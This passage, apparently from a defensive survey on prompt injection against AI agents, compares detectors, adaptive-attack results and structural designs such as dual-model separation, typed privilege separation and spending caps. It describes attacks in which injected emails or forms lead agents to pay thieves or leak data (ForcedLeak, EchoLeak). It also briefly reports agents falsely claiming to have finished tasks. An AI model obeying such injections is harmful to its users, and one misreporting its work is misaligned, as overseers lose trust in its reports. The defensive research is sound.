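An agent can also give a good answer without doing the work as intended. In one of the runs that Iannillo and colleagues examined, the agent converted a series of units from memory without calling the conversion tool. A language model acting as judge gave it 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task. The researchers found plausible answers with little evidence of proper tool use in 27 of the 450 runs with faults and 21 of the 450 matching runs without faults, so broken tools were not the main reason.

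The agent's account of what it did can also be wrong. Shapira and colleagues report several cases in which agents said they had finished when the state of the system showed they had not. One agent disabled its email client to try to protect a secret, but did not properly check that the secret was gone. For an invoice payment, the bank's record is better evidence than the assistant's confirmation, because it shows how many payments went out, for how much and to whom.

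### Why most alarms may be false

Even a monitor with a low false alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms if attacks are much rarer than its mistakes. Suppose one session in 10,000 contains an attack, and the growth monitor has the 0.19% false alarm rate that Zhang and colleagues measured. It would raise about 19 false alarms in the 9,999 harmless sessions, so even if it also caught the attack, only one of its roughly 20 alarms would be real.

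The general formula for the share of alarms that are real is

$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi)f}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of sessions with an attack, $d$ is the share of attacks the monitor catches and $f$ is its false alarm rate. With $\pi = 0.0001$, $d = 1$ and $f = 0.0019$, the answer is about 5%. If one session in 100 contained an attack, it would be about 84%. The same monitor could therefore be very informative for a company under heavy attack and mostly a source of interruptions for another.

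The attack rate in this example is assumed, and the false alarm rate is uncertain because it is based on only two errors. The monitor raised no false alarms in the first set of 210 harmless sessions, but the researchers give an upper bound of 1.4% for a sample of that size. At that rate, there would be about 140 false alarms for each real alarm.

Requiring two signs before raising an alarm would help less than multiplying their false alarm rates suggests. If two monitors each had a false alarm rate of 0.19% and their errors were independent, both would raise a false alarm in about one session in 277,000. But their errors are unlikely to be independent, because one broken tool can cause repeated calls and rapid token growth in the same run. An attacker can also aim to keep a run within normal ranges.

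Twenty alarms in 10,000 sessions may still be worth investigating, since a person spending five minutes on each could review them all in 100 minutes. If the host instead ended every flagged session automatically, it would interrupt 19 legitimate tasks to stop one attack. That might be acceptable when the agent is about to make a large payment, but hard to justify when it is only summarising a document.

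## What it means for a defence not to depend on detection

A structural defence has a guarantee that holds whether or not anyone recognises the injection. A detector, by contrast, limits the damage from an attack only if it detects it. One can test whether a defence is structural by assuming that the model has obeyed the injected text and working out what the attacker can still achieve.

An agent might look up its user's account number, then read an email and summarise it. If the agent can also fetch web pages, an attacker's email could get it to request a web address that contains the account number. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) analyses a defence in which the host withdraws the fetching tool as soon as the agent reads the email. The model may still obey the email and try to fetch the page, but the host refuses the call and the number stays private. The agent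 also can't fetch pages for legitimate reasons after reading an email.

The test works because a model that obeys an injection has so far only produced text. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) argues that the harm comes when the host runs the resulting call. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) base their designs on a similar principle: once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text should be unable to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while both the agents and their defences rely on current kinds of language model.

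### Noninterference and weaker guarantees

Noninterference is a stricter requirement, which computer scientists first developed for ordinary programs. Applied to agents, it means that two runs that differ only in untrusted text take the same consequential actions. These are actions with effects outside the run, such as payments, emails and deletions. If $T$ is the trusted input, $U$ and $U'$ are two versions of the untrusted text, and $C$ is the resulting sequence of consequential actions, then

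$$C(T,U) = C(T,U') \quad \text{for all } T,\ U,\ U'$$

Models choose their words partly at random, so the comparison has to use the same random draws in both runs.

No injection could steer an agent that satisfied noninterference into a harmful action, but the agent would not be much use. The office assistant should pay $200 if the invoice is for $200 and $300 if it is for $300, so doing its job violates noninterference. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) also reject the version of noninterference that protects secrets, on the grounds that it would more or less bar an agent from using any tool with publicly visible effects after reading something confidential.

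One weaker requirement is to fix only the control flow, so that untrusted text cannot add a second call to `pay_invoice` but can still change the account number in the first. Another, from *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026), is that the agent's decisions depend only on the parts of the untrusted text that matter to the task. The total on an invoice could then affect the payment, but an instruction in the margin could not. This second requirement is close to what users want, but it is hard to check automatically because someone has to decide which parts matter.

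Dongol (2026), in *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, avoids that decision by comparing the agent with a reference agent. The reference follows the same plan under the same host rules and reads untrusted text as data, but never obeys it. Leaving aside bugs that occur whatever the attacker writes, the requirement, called relative integrity, is roughly

$$B_{\text{agent}}(T) \subseteq B_{\text{reference}}(T)$$

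where $B(T)$ is the set of action sequences that an attacker could bring about by choosing the untrusted text.

In Dongol's example, a user asks an agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email, and the invoice contains an instruction that the agent obeys. If the instruction is to make an extra payment to Mallory or to delete Bob's email, the agent violates relative integrity, because no invoice could make the reference do either. If the instruction is to change the payee to Mallory, the agent still satisfies relative integrity, because the reference would also pay Mallory if her name were in the payee field. An ordinary forged invoice would have gained the attacker just as much. Relative integrity therefore covers the harm that prompt injection adds to a task, and the company still has to guard against forged invoices in some other way.

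The comparison requires a plan that the agent sets before it reads anything untrusted. The office assistant chooses each call after reading the result of the previous one, so it has no plan to compare against. A host that refused every call would also satisfy relative integrity, so developers have to measure utility separately.

None of these guarantees automatically covers resource use. An agent could make the same payment after five steps or five hundred and still satisfy noninterference, unless the steps themselves are defined as consequential actions.

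### Six defences under the test

Whether a defence passes the test depends on which harm the company wants to prevent.

| Defence | What happens once the model has obeyed | Harm it still reliably limits |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to ignore injections | Nothing else stands in the way | None |
| Classifier that screens incoming text | It has already let the text through | None |
| Second model that judges each call | It may block the call or may misjudge it | None |
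| Growth alarm that ends the run | Fixed code still measures each step | Continued work after one very large tool return |
| Allow-list of payees or websites | The host still refuses anything not on the list | Payments or messages to anyone else |
| Spending cap | The host still stops at the limit | Total money lost |

Training and classifiers fail because the test starts from the assumption that they haven't worked. They can still make that situation rare.

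The second model is a harder case because it acts after the first model has obeyed. But it is also a language model, so an attacker's text can mislead it too. An article published by O'Reilly therefore recommends that ordinary code make the final check. A strict version of the test assumes that every model that reads untrusted text has obeyed it. Even a judge that resists every instruction can make mistakes, as the judge that let through most of Choi and colleagues' data injections did. AttriGuard also fails the strict test because it relies on a model to rewrite tool returns.

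A growth alarm is a simple arithmetic check, so the wording of injected text cannot stop it from going off. If the alarm ends the run, it prevents further spending after a sudden jump in input. But it does not limit steady growth below its threshold or prevent a payment to the wrong account.

An allow-list firmly guarantees only that an agent stays within the list. In September 2025, researchers at the security company Noma disclosed ForcedLeak, a flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce. According to O'Reilly, an attacker could hide instructions in a web form for sales enquiries, and when an employee later asked the agent to process the enquiry, the agent would send customer data to an outside server. One domain on Salesforce's list of trusted domains had expired, and the researchers registered it again for about $5. The check worked as designed, but the list was out of date. Even an accurate list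 of payees would not stop the office assistant from paying a real supplier twice.

A spending cap also leaves gaps in protecting money, and it can't keep the payroll files private. In the article's sample policy, a purchasing agent may approve invoices of up to $50,000 from registered vendors, but needs a person's approval above $10,000. The host rejects an invoice for $1.2 million even if an injection has led the model to approve it. But these rules would let the agent approve ten invoices of $9,000 each without asking anyone. A cap on the total would limit that loss, though an attack could then use up the budget and leave real invoices unpaid.

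The same system can even satisfy a requirement on its actions and still leak secrets. Dongol finds this in a model of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. The agent only placed an image in its answer, as it often does, so its actions satisfied relative integrity. But the image's web address contained the user's data, so the data leaked.

*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) describes a borderline design. One model reads untrusted text but cannot take privileged actions, and a second model takes those actions but sees only short hints from the first. This separation is structural, but if the second model obeys a malicious hint, nothing else is certain to stop the attack. The design therefore also relies on the researchers' observation that attacks on the latest models tend to need long texts, and on a detector that screens each hint. It may work well, but its protection is probabilistic.

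### The argument against relying on detection

The argument has four premises:

1. Detectors and trained models make mistakes on some inputs.
2. An attacker who knows the defence can find those inputs.
3. Some attacks look the same as honest messages.
4. For some harms, a single success is enough.

If all four premises hold, an agent that can do serious harm needs some protection that works when detection fails. Whether the fourth is true depends on the job. It is true of a large bank transfer, but probably not of a summary that someone will read and can correct.

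#### Attackers who adapt to the defence

The best evidence for the first two premises comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which tested twelve published defences, some against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The researchers chose an attack method likely to work against each defence. Their automated methods proposed a text, scored the result and used the score to improve the next attempt. The researchers also ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break defences by hand.

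| Kind of defence | Defence | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wording in the prompt | Spotlighting | Over 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% |
| | RPO (jailbreaks) | 98% |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers (jailbreaks) | 100% |
| | StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate classifier | Protect AI | Over 90% |
| | PromptGuard | Over 90% |
| | Model Armor | Over 90% |
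| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Information hidden from the attacker | Data Sentinel | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| | MELON | 95% |

Fixed attacks had made these defences look much stronger, succeeding as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human competitors collectively succeeded in all of them.

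Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, in the classifier tests, access to the detector's confidence score. An attacker who emails the office assistant and never sees its response would probably do worse, unless they could practise on their own copy of the product. The researchers also used different benchmarks for different defences, so the rates can't be used to rank the defences. All twelve defences depend on a model resisting an attack or on software recognising one, so the results are not evidence against structural defences.

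#### Honest and dishonest messages that look the same

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) defends the third premise. It points out that an email may claim, for example, that a department head has approved a refund, instead of giving a suspicious order. Whether the agent should act depends on whether the claim is true.

One study used 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. One version claimed that the recipient's assistant already had permission to reply, and the other said that an automated reply would be fine. Two of Meta's injection classifiers scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This shows that a false claim of permission can get past them. The study did not test how well they spot ordinary injections, since neither version contained one.

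In another test, an attacking model repeatedly revised emails to make an assistant send a reply when its user had asked only for something like a summary. It succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 0.67% for the unrevised emails. The best of these emails also worked on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases and on Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6%. The assistant's instructions forbade it to ask the user before sending, which removed an obvious safeguard. A host that withheld `send_email` during read-only tasks would have stopped all of these attacks.

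Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also prove a small theorem. Suppose the paper supplier's usual address sends the office assistant an email announcing a new bank account. Either the supplier wrote it or a thief has taken over the mailbox, and everything the assistant can see is the same in both cases. If it pays the new account with probability $p$, then

$$\underbrace{p}_{\text{pays the thief}} + \underbrace{(1-p)}_{\text{refuses the real supplier}} = 1$$

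An assistant that pays 10% of the time will pay the thief in 10% of fraudulent cases and refuse the supplier in 90% of honest ones. Better judgement cannot reduce both errors, because the assistant has no other information to use.

An employee can tell the two cases apart by phoning the supplier on a number already on file, because the call provides new evidence. The theorem does not establish that such indistinguishable cases arise in every deployment, as the paper acknowledges, so it does not prove the "always" in the title. The theorem also applies to fixed rules. A rule against paying new accounts blocks payment to the thief, but also to every supplier who has really changed banks.

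#### The Defense Trilemma

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, prove a limit on defences that process each prompt before the model reads it. Such a defence $D$ turns a prompt $x$ into $D(x)$. A function $f(x)$ measures how far the model's behaviour departs from what it should be, and a prompt is safe if $f(x)$ is below a threshold $\tau$. The theorem shows that no defence can have all three of these properties:

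- It is continuous, so similar prompts have similar rewrites.
- It preserves utility, so $D(x) = x$ for every safe prompt.
- It is complete, so $f(D(x)) < \tau$ for every prompt.

The proof also assumes that $f$ is continuous, that both safe and unsafe prompts exist, and that the space of prompts is connected, meaning it doesn't split into separate pieces.

A simple case shows why. Let the prompts be the numbers from 0 to 1, with $f(x) = x$ and $\tau = 0.5$. The defence leaves every number below 0.5 unchanged, so $D(0.5) = 0.5$ by continuity. That is not below the threshold, so the defence is incomplete.

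The proof is correct, and the researchers checked it by computer, but its assumptions exclude most practical defences. A filter that replaces every number from 0.5 upwards with 0 is complete and leaves safe prompts alone, but it is not continuous. Neither is a classifier that blocks some messages and passes others. Bhatt and colleagues state that their theorem does not rule out such classifiers, blocklists, better training, changes to the model's architecture, checks on its output or human review.

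Real prompts also consist of separate tokens, not points on a continuous line. For such prompts, the paper proves that a complete defence that leaves safe prompts unchanged must give at least two different inputs the same output. A filter does this whenever it replaces an attack with a harmless message, so the result is hardly an objection to filters. In the continuous case, the prompt that gets through may sit exactly at the threshold, where the model's behaviour may be harmless. Proving that clearly unsafe prompts also get through requires a further assumption about how steeply $f$ rises.

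The theorem therefore adds little to the case against the detectors companies actually use. The experiments with adaptive attackers are much stronger evidence.

### What low attack success rates mean

The best reply to this argument is that recent models resist injection far better than the models tested in most of these experiments. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces July 2026 results from a benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan. The Decoder adds the figure for Claude Fable 5.

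| Model | Developer | Attack succeeded within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

Muse Spark did best among the models from other developers, so attacks must have succeeded at least 16.5% of the time against any Google model in the comparison. With a single attempt, attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.8. According to The Decoder, Opus 5's system card (the developer's report on its tests of the model) also says that no attacks succeeded across 129 browser scenarios. Newer models have come out since.

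If each attempt had the same independent chance $p$ of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

For Opus 5, with $p = 0.002$ and $k = 15$, the formula gives 3.0%, above the measured 2.0%. It probably overestimates because some scenarios are easier to attack than others, and in some every attempt fails.

Repeated attempts can still make an attack much more likely to succeed. VentureBeat reports figures from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, one attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. A model's success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the setting and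 the number of attempts.

An attacker can also try many targets once each. At a success rate of 0.2%, sending one email to each of 10,000 assistants would produce about 20 successes, if those assistants resembled the ones in the benchmark. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence, if the scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks. Real attackers choose the attacks that work best, so their success rate could be higher.

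Low rates also apply only to the kinds of attack tested. In Choi and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2 resisted nearly all instruction injections but often fell for forged facts.

For a task with little at stake, such as summarising public web pages, a 0.2% attack success rate may well be good enough, and structural restrictions could reduce usefulness more than they reduce harm. For an assistant that can make large payments, the same rate is a reason to limit what a successful attack can do. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

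### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

A rule of thumb helps developers decide which abilities to combine in one agent. In 2025, Willison described a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. An attacker may be able to get an agent with all three to hand over its user's data. Removing any one of them prevents that theft, even if the model obeys every injection. The office assistant has all three, because it reads company files, opens emails from strangers and can send email.

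The trifecta rule covers only data theft. Suppose an assistant reads suppliers' emails and can delete files from the company's archive, but cannot send anything out. It lacks one part of the trifecta, yet an injection could still get it to delete the archive.

Meta's Rule of Two, also from 2025, covers this case. It recommends that an agent have no more than two of the following in one session:

- it processes untrusted input;
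- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should not work without supervision, such as a person's approval. The archive assistant has all three, so it would need supervision.

An agent can satisfy the Rule of Two and still do harm. For example, an agent that reads customers' messages and posts answers on a public web page might have no access to anything sensitive, but an injection could get it to post false prices.

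Neither rule limits an agent's running costs. A research agent that only reads public web pages and writes a summary for its user has only one of Meta's three properties and one part of the trifecta. A malicious page could still keep it working long after it had found the answer. Costa and colleagues list raising running costs, through extra steps or needless use of expensive tools, as a possible goal for an attacker. Removing access to private data or the ability to send messages would not shorten such a run, so the host would need to limit steps or spending.

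## Keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses actions

Once a model has read an attacker's text, it is safest to assume that the attacker controls everything the model writes next, including its tool calls. Willison adopted this rule when reviewing the design patterns paper by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, which aims to stop such text from triggering consequential actions. The paper applies the same principle to the agent's output, which should not leak data through links or mislead another agent. The simplest way to follow this principle is to keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses actions.

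### Six design patterns

Each of the paper's six patterns forbids something that an ordinary agent can do.

| Pattern | What it forbids | What injected text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | Actions outside a fixed list, and any view of their results | Nothing through tool returns |
| Plan-then-execute | Tool calls outside a plan made before reading | Change the values in planned calls |
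| Map-reduce | Tools for the models that read documents, and free-form answers from them | Falsify the answer about its own document |
| Dual-model | Untrusted text in the context of the model that has the tools | Falsify a value that goes into a call |
| Code-then-execute | Actions outside a program written before reading | Change the values the program handles |
| Context minimisation | Keeping the user's prompt in the context after it has served its purpose | Influence the first step, such as a database query |

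Context minimisation mainly defends against attacks by the user. In the paper's example, a customer asks a chatbot for a quote on a car and adds text meant to win a large discount. The model turns the request into a database query, and the host removes the customer's words before the model writes its reply.

If the office assistant used an action-selector, the company would write a fixed list of commands, such as one that pays a supplier's approved invoice using the amount and account number in the company's own records. The model would match the employee's request to a command and never see the result, so no email could influence it. However, someone else would have to read the invoice and enter it in the records, which is much of the work the assistant was supposed to do.

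With plan-then-execute, the model commits to calling `search_mail`, `read_file`, `pay_invoice` and `send_email` before it opens the mailbox, and the host blocks any other call. An email asking for a second payment fails because the plan contains only one. Injected text also can't make the assistant keep checking the payment unless the plan includes a loop. But the amount, the account number and the wording of the confirmation depend on the supplier's text, so an attacker can change any of them.

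Map-reduce suits requests such as sending this month's invoices to the auditors. The host gives each file to a separate model that has no tools and can only answer yes or no to whether the file is an invoice. The host then attaches the files marked yes to an email. Instructions in a malicious file can get that file included, as could making it look like an invoice, but they can't affect the answers about other files. This protection would disappear if the model writing the email also read the attachments.

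### The dual-model pattern

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing an assistant's work between two models. The planner receives the user's request and chooses tool calls but never receives untrusted text. The reader processes untrusted text but has no tools. The host passes values between them, and the planner refers to those values by names such as `$ACCOUNT` without seeing their contents.

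An invoice payment would run as follows.

1. The employee asks the assistant to pay this month's invoice from the paper supplier. The planner proposes `search_mail` and asks the host to store the result as `$EMAIL`.
2. The host runs the search, stores the email and tells the planner only that `$EMAIL` is ready.
3. The planner has `read_file` open the attachment, which the host stores as `$INVOICE`.
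4. The planner asks for the amount and account number in `$INVOICE`. The host passes the question and the invoice to the reader.
5. The host stores the reader's answers as `$AMOUNT` and `$ACCOUNT`.
6. The planner proposes `pay_invoice` with `$AMOUNT` and `$ACCOUNT`. The host fills in the stored values and makes the payment.

Suppose the invoice contains an instruction to make a second payment to a stranger. The reader may obey and write a complete `pay_invoice` call instead of an amount. The host never runs anything the reader writes, so it stores this text as `$AMOUNT`, and the payment to the supplier fails because `$AMOUNT` is not a number. The planner has not seen the instruction, so nothing prompts it to propose a second payment, and the stranger receives no money.

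If the instruction tells the reader to give the stranger's account number as the supplier's, the host stores that number as `$ACCOUNT` in step 5 and pays the stranger in step 6. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, credits a Google DeepMind paper with pointing out this flaw in his design. The paper's system, CaMeL, extends the dual-model pattern by checking where each value came from before a tool uses it.

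A false value can also carry secrets. Dongol assumes that an attacker can choose how the reader's answer depends on everything the reader is given with the question. If the planner asks for a reply based on a stranger's email and the payroll, the reply could contain salaries, and the planner would send it without seeing them. It is therefore safer to give the reader only the material each question requires.

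Willison himself called the solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that passes the reader's text to the planner can undo the protection. Whatever the employee types also reaches the planner as trusted input, including text pasted from a website. The reader's summary, when the host displays it, may contain text meant to persuade the employee to copy private data somewhere unsafe.

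Some systems use the same name for a weaker design. *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing the safety of multi-agent systems, includes a "dual-LLM" defence in which the reader summarises each tool return and the model with the tools reads the summary. Willison's design does not let the model with the tools read such summaries, because a summary can repeat an injection.

### Plans that depend on what the text says

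Planning is harder when the next step depends on untrusted text that the planner does not receive. For example, the employee may want the assistant to pay the invoice only if the price has not risen. The planner can include steps for both outcomes and have the reader answer yes or no, but the plan has to cover every possible outcome in advance.

This is especially hard for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because the screen keeps changing. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), a planner wrote a complete set of branches before seeing anything. Its plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo tasks. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, the design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

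Injected text could not add an action to these plans, but it could still mislead the model reading the screen and send the agent down the wrong branch, for example to a malicious website. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. Even a yes-or-no answer can therefore do as much harm as the worst branch it can select. In the invoice example, the agent might pay an increased price, which is much less serious than emptying the account.

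### Letting the planner see numbers and fixed choices

Sometimes a planner can't list the branches without knowing something about the untrusted text. For example, it can't plan how to fix a software bug without knowing roughly what the bug is. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2026) address this in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*. They let the model that reads the untrusted text send the planner only four types of data: whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a list that the developer has written. They argue that an injected instruction needs free text, which none of these types allows.

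The types also limit how much information gets through. A field with $N$ possible values carries at most

$$\log_2 N \text{ bits}$$

A true-or-false value carries 1 bit, a score from 0 to 10 about 3.5 bits, and a choice among 50 suppliers about 5.6 bits. A hundred characters of free text, with 95 possible characters in each position, can carry about 657 bits.

A whole number with no upper limit could in principle encode a message, with digits standing for letters. For an attack to work, the planner would have to decode the message and obey it, which seems unlikely when the field is supposed to contain a line number. Jacob and colleagues limit the length of lists to prevent this kind of decoding, and limiting the size of each number would strengthen the argument. A fixed set of choices is safer still, because an attacker can only select wording the developer has already approved.

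Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, has a similar option for data that can take only a few values, but *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that the option was off in FIDES's own evaluation. Jacob and colleagues tested the idea on three agents.

| Agent and model | What the planner learns from untrusted text | Tasks completed, undefended → defended | Attack success, undefended → defended |
|---|---|---|---|
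| Online shopping, GPT-4o | Two scores from 0 to 10 for each product review | 21.8% → 22.4% | 31.7% → 0% |
| Meeting scheduling, GPT-4o | Suggested times from a fixed list | 90.0% → 91.0% | 63.0% → 0% |
| Bug fixing, GPT-5.2 | The type of bug and the location of suspicious code | 68.3% → 45.0% | 98.9% → 0% |

The defence lost almost no useful information in the first two cases, where a few numbers or times contained nearly everything the agent needed. It lost more with bug reports, because their explanations often matter. To recover some of that information, the researchers had one model draft three possible repairs without seeing the report. A second model read the report and returned only the number of the best repair.

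False information can still get through. A dishonest review can give a product a perfect score, but the shopping agent uses the median score, so one such review among many has little effect. Choosing the fields is also hard, and the researchers did considerable testing on the bug-fixing agent before settling on a set.

The choice of type matters a lot for the office assistant. A rule that allows any whole number would allow the stranger's account number. If the reader instead has to choose the payee from the company's list of suppliers, and the host looks up the account in the company's records, an attacker can redirect the payment only to another supplier on the list. The attacker could still inflate the amount, and the assistant couldn't pay a new supplier until somebody added it to the list.

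### Letting the planner see short text

Other designs let some free text through but limit its length. For a coding agent, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest having a separate model turn outside documentation into a strictly formatted list of functions, with names of no more than 30 characters. They think an injection is unlikely to survive this. Willison is less sure, because a creative attacker might fit a harmful suggestion into a name of that length.

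In AgentSys, a system by Wen and colleagues, the main agent states before each tool call which fields it wants back, such as a name and an email address. A temporary worker agent then reads the tool's output and fills them in. Text fields can be any length. The host checks only that the worker's answer is valid JSON, so the list of fields guides the worker but doesn't strictly limit it.

Unlike Willison's reader, the worker can call more tools. A second model has to approve any call that might have side effects, and it sees the user's request and the earlier calls but no tool returns. If it refuses, a third model strips the tool return of anything that looks like an instruction, and the worker starts again. The worker can retry only a limited number of times.

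The table gives results from AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini.

| Version | Ordinary tasks completed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.54% | 30.66% |
| Approval and cleaning, without separate workers | 62.49% | 8.62% |
| Separate workers alone | 56.10% | 2.19% |
| Full AgentSys | 64.36% | 0.78% |

Separating the workers prevented most of the attacks. The other two models mainly restored usefulness, probably because the worker could recover from a suspicious email instead of failing. Using them also means relying on a model's judgement, so other attacks could succeed more often than the 0.78% measured for these.

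Twin Agent limits the length of the message instead. Hu and colleagues describe the action at step $t$ with a formula that, slightly simplified, also covers the other designs:

$$A_t = \pi(T,\ M_t,\ I_t)$$

Here $T$ is the trusted text, $I_t$ is what the acting model has done so far, and $M_t$ is the message it receives from the model that reads untrusted text. In the strict dual-model pattern, $M_t$ is empty. In type-directed separation, it contains only data of the permitted types. In Twin Agent, it is a hint of up to 100 or 200 characters, depending on the benchmark.

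The reading model has access to everything the acting model has done, so it needs to send only the information missing for the next step. If the acting model is fixing a bug, for instance, the reading model might send a note that the error appears only with dates before 1970, without summarising the whole bug report.

On 232 bug reports containing injections, GPT-5.2 fixed 61.2% of the bugs without a defence and 62.5% as a Twin Agent, while attack success fell from 97.0% to 0%. A version with no messages between the models was equally safe but fixed no bugs. When Jacob and colleagues used restricted types, the same model fixed 45.0% of the bugs in a similar set of reports, so allowing a short piece of free text seems to help a lot on this kind of task.

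Other results were more mixed. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on AgentDojo, attack success fell from 41.5% to 0.1%. The share of tasks completed rose slightly overall but fell from 90.5% to 66.7% on the Slack tasks. Attacks still succeeded on two of 60 customer-management and finance tasks (3.3%).

None of these attacks was written for Twin Agent. An attack designed for it succeeded in 4.7% of the bug-fixing runs. The tests by Hu and colleagues also mostly cover harmful actions, but a 100-character hint is long enough to contain a stranger's bank account number.

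### The OpenClaw separation experiment

Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, tried to measure how much of the protection comes from separating the agents and how much from restricting the messages between them. They took attacks from LLMail-Inject, a Microsoft challenge in which participants tried to make an email assistant send unauthorised messages. Filtering and removing duplicates left 22,899 attacks that had worked in the original challenge. Only 649 (2.83%) worked against a single OpenClaw agent running on GPT-5-mini.

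The researchers then tried those 649 attacks on three other versions. In the isolated version, one agent read the emails and could only store a summary, while a second agent read the summary and could send email. In the structured version, a single agent put its summary into JSON fields for the sender, subject, content and action items. The last version combined the two.

| Version | Successful attacks | Attack success rate |
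|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 649 | 100% |
| Structured messages alone | 92 | 14.18% |
| Isolation alone | 2 | 0.31% |
| Both | 0 | 0% |

Structured messages alone were much weaker because the model that read the attacker's text could still send email. They did worst against attempts to get budget figures sent out, where 49 of 173 attacks succeeded. Isolation took `send_email` away from the reading agent, so no injection could make that agent send email.

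But the second agent still read free text derived from the emails. Cheng and Tsao found injected content in 63.7% of the summaries in the combined version. They had a filter that could have blocked suspicious summaries, but they let everything through to measure the leakage. The second agent therefore often received part of an injection and did not act on it. The zero partly reflects how GPT-5-mini responded to these summaries. A strict dual-model design would have kept the summaries away from the agent that could send email.

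A fixed set of attacks also can't show how an attacker who knew about the defence would adapt. The participants wrote these attacks for a different assistant, and nobody designed them to survive a summary and persuade a second agent. Zero successes in 649 suggests a true rate below about 0.5%, at 95% confidence, but only for attacks like these.

The selection of the attacks may also exaggerate the improvement. Models respond partly at random, so some of the 649 attacks might have failed on a second attempt against the same single agent. An attack succeeded only if it led to an unauthorised email, so one that put a false account number into the summary would have counted as a failure. The experiment also did not measure how many ordinary tasks each version could complete.

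### What the patterns paper concedes in its case studies

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply their patterns to ten kinds of application and describe frankly what each design would lose or leave unprotected. They did not build or test these designs, so the case studies are reasoned judgements.

In several cases, an attacker can still lie about their own document. If a separate model reads each CV, a job applicant can't make a screening system reject other candidates, but can still get the model reading their CV to overstate their experience. A product review can claim that a product has every good quality. The paper points out that a well-written CV or review could have achieved much the same without an injection.

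A list of permitted commands may also allow more than it seems to. Suppose an assistant that organises files commits to a plan that only searches for and moves files. Injected text could still change what it searches for and where it moves the results, putting confidential files in a public folder. Having a separate model classify each file prevents this, but a malicious file can still end up in the wrong place.

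Other designs make the agent less useful. An agent that answers questions from a database is safer if its model never reads the results, but then it can't judge whether they answer the question. A coding agent that sees only a formal list of functions misses the explanations and examples that programmers rely on. For these reasons, the paper recommends combining patterns and building agents for specific applications.

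The email and calendar assistant is the closest of the ten to the office assistant. A fixed plan prevents an email from adding new actions, but the email can still influence who receives a message and what it says. If one model reads the emails and another plans the actions, the reading model can still hide confidential information in a draft reply, or write an injection aimed at the user's colleagues, and the planning model will send the draft without reading it. The paper also discusses asking the user to approve each message, but even a careful person might miss information hidden in invisible characters.

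## Checking each tool call against rules that injected text cannot change

In the dual-model pattern, an agent can still pay the wrong person even though its planner never reads untrusted text. The model that does read it may return a stranger's account number, which the host then passes to `pay_invoice`. The host could catch this by checking the finished call before running it, when it has the tool's name, the values in the call and, if it has tracked them, the source of each value.

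### The reference monitor

In security engineering, a reference monitor is code that decides whether to allow each attempt to use a protected resource. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a 1972 report for the US Air Force. The report required the monitor to run on every attempt, resist tampering, and be small enough for people to verify.

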